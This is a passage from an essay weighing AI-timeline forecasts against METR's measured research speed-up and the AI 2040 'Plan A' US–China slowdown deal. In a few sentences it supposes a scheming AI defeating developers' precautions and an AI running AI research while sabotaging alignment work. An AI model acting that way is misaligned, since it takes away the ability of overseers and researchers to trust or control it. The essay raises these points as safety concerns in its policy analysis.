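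Lifland and colleagues say the new figure puts reality five months ahead of AI 2027. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, quotes Greenblatt as placing the current speed-up at around March 2027 in the story, five months after October, the month METR assessed. The match is loose because AI 2027's 4x multiplier for March covers only software. If software makes up half to two-thirds of progress, overall progress in the story is then 2.5 to 3 times as fast, well above the current 1.7x. That would put reality at an earlier point in the scenario, with a lead of less than five months. The 1.7x figure would match March only if software supplied less than a quarter of progress.

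The November comparison also covers only one measure, while the 70–90% figure from August averaged several. In those three months, the forecasters' assessment of AI's contribution to research went from well behind the scenario to ahead of it, mostly because they replaced their own estimate with METR's evidence.

### Seven dates from one acceleration

All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030, and he gave it a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027.

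Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which differ by more than a year.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The same, but also requiring a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 | Later than February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
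| Growth in the software speed-up for each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line method is the easiest to defend. It assumes AI will not speed up research any further, and still gives a date in 2027 because the recent pace is much faster than before. Only one of the two dates comes from a calculation that allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

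The team got the February 2027 date by keeping its existing model, discarding the simulations that did not match METR's figure, and looking at when the rest reached the milestone. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of simulations had progressed fast enough to match the figure. In a typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

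Filtering works well if the model is sound and the world is following one of its less likely paths. If the model is wrong, the surviving simulations may match the evidence for bad reasons, and their dates mean little. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors that could explain the surprise but reached no strong conclusions.

Adding the requirement for May makes the result later because it removes simulations in which AI's contribution grew too quickly. The two requirements together imply that the contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months. Most of the simulations that reached 1.7x in November were growing even faster than that.

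The latest date, mid-2028, relies on Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed. Lifland and colleagues suspect these estimates are too high, but also that assuming a steady exponential is too cautious. The seven methods are not fully independent, since most start from METR's assessment or Anthropic's own data. If AI's part in the acceleration is much smaller than METR thinks, several of the dates will move together.

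### How much of the acceleration is AI's

Tadepalli, the GovAI economist, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later grew less comfortable with them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trend implied, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks an increase in experiment compute is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

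In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that counting R&D compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. With METR's total of 1.9x, AI's part would be below about 1.45x.

One answer is that AI also caused the shift of chips into research, by making it worthwhile to give researchers more of them. That would fairly describe the past year, but it is a weaker basis for extending the trend, because a company can move a given chip into research only once.

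Tadepalli also finds the implied labour uplift hard to believe. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

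The conversion follows from the formula, but the baseline is GPT-5.2, which was already useful to programmers, so the uplift over working without AI must be larger than 1.3x. OpenAI's researchers may also gain less from AI than Anthropic's do. The survey still makes 7x look high, and it has the advantage of asking people what they would give up instead of how fast they feel.

Lifland and colleagues also forecast what comes after the superhuman AI researcher, giving a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR measured progress in AI research, and that other fields may need data that nobody can collect quickly. METR's evidence can't settle this. The dispute matters less for alignment than for the economy, because an AI that has taken over AI research could sabotage alignment work without being good at medicine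 or law.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the update but not its size. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

### Plan A

The ten-year plan predates all this. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it on 9 July in *AI 2040*, calling it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Like AI 2027, it is written as a dated story. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 without the two governments' intervention.

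The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Its writers do not expect governments to adopt it, but they intend the later events in the story as forecasts of what would happen if governments did. They contrast the plan with Plans B, C, D and S, which represent the other main ways the United States could respond or fail to respond. Greenblatt, one of the writers, had used similar letters for his own plans in 2025.

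The deal makes all AI research public, so that governments can see what developers are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and all of them move slowly towards superintelligence together. Countries also enter "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase borrowed from nuclear deterrence. Openness removes much of the reward for racing in secret, but it also removes any leader's head start, so the plan depends on the limits holding.

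Those limits apply to AI progress and robot production, and they slow AI down without stopping it. Even under limits that a footnote describes as severe, the world economy grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. The AI systems doing alignment research in that decade would be far more capable than today's.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the plan as a full scenario because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. The supplements on their website include an alignment roadmap and a plan for governing space, both filed under "speculative analysis."

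### What ten years would buy

Plan A lowers the required speed-up by lengthening the window for alignment work. If ten years of work remain, a ten-year window requires no speed-up. If 45 years remain, extending the window from six months to ten years cuts the required speed-up from 90x to 4.5x, which is below Greenblatt's 5–10x.

The ten-year delay, from 2030 to 2040, is as long as the lead time in Greenblatt's 2025 version of Plan A. Even if safety research ran at only twice the human pace, the delay would allow for 20 years' worth of work.

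Slowing AI development also slows the growth of AI's help with research, as Carlsmith's two feedback loops imply. In Plan A this effect is modest, because capabilities keep rising within the limits. The deal is signed about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and delays it until about 11 years after the signing. Developers would therefore make the remaining progress at roughly one-eleventh of the speed they would have reached by racing, with time to study each generation of AI before building the next.

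More time would also provide some things that AI-accelerated research can't. Governments could examine safety cases properly, and alignment researchers could watch how a method performs over years of use and notice failures that develop slowly.

All of this assumes that the extra years begin while people can still trust or control the AI they have. If developers have already built a scheming AI that can defeat their precautions, a later deal would not restore that trust or control. People would have ten years to work, but the AI doing most of the research could be working against them.

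### A deal in 2029 and an AI researcher in 2027

The scenario's deal, set in 2029, was already rather late by Kokotajlo's August forecast, in which he gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before that year. The scenario fitted Lifland's dates better, since his median for the Automated Coder was January 2030.

Since November, the dates have no longer fit for any of them. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would come one to two years before the deal, or more if the signing is late in 2029. The forecasters' own odds also imply a roughly even chance that AI will surpass top experts at nearly everything at least a year before the deal.

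The AI Futures Project wrote in July that it wanted something like Plan A soon, because it was uncertain how much time was left, and that it chose dates because a concrete story needs them. In the scenario, governments act "only in the nick of time". On this reading, 2029 was a date chosen for the story, and the recommendation was always to act earlier. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but the scenario was written to test a path to a deal, and it does not test one that produces a deal by 2027.

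The forecasters' recommendations have changed accordingly. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. Ideally, they want the whole industry to pause first and an international agreement to follow. They say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They add that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself.

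In July, the AI Futures Project did not expect the company that won the race to have much of a lead or to slow down on its own. An industry-wide pause would not require any company to stop alone, but competitors would still have to agree to it and check on one another. Without a government to enforce the pause, each company could gain by breaking it.

A reader commenting on the July announcement doubts the political timetable even for 2029. The plan seems to need American leaders to see AI by 2028 as a race with China to superintelligence, and the commenter thinks politicians treat AI and China as separate issues. The commenter also expects a frightened government to take over the AI companies, which the plan's alternatives don't include. A takeover might speed up a deal by leaving fewer parties to persuade, or prevent one by turning the companies into a national weapons programme.

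Under the new dates, superintelligence is perhaps as likely as not to arrive by early 2028. Jurkovic, who co-wrote the original AI 2027 timelines forecast, concludes that a pause or drastic slowdown would have to begin within six to 12 months in many of the cases where the leading company has not solved alignment. Jurkovic recommends lobbying California's government and persuading the companies directly, without waiting for governments to act. Jurkovic considers lobbying the federal government promising only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happens within six months. If Jurkovic is right, a deal between the US and China is among the measures least likely to arrive in time.

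Mowshowitz writes that a good plan must not presume more time than 2027 allows, and must not fail if the crucial events come later. Plan A does badly on the first criterion. It does well on the second, because the work on verification and transparency will still be useful if the superhuman AI researcher takes until 2030, as Lifland's August dates would have allowed.

The pause would also have to last until the deal, which means at least 18 months if companies stopped in mid-2027 and governments needed until 2029 to agree. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts Chinese developers about four to six months behind the leading American ones. At their present pace, they would catch up within half a year of the start of an American pause, long before a deal in 2029.
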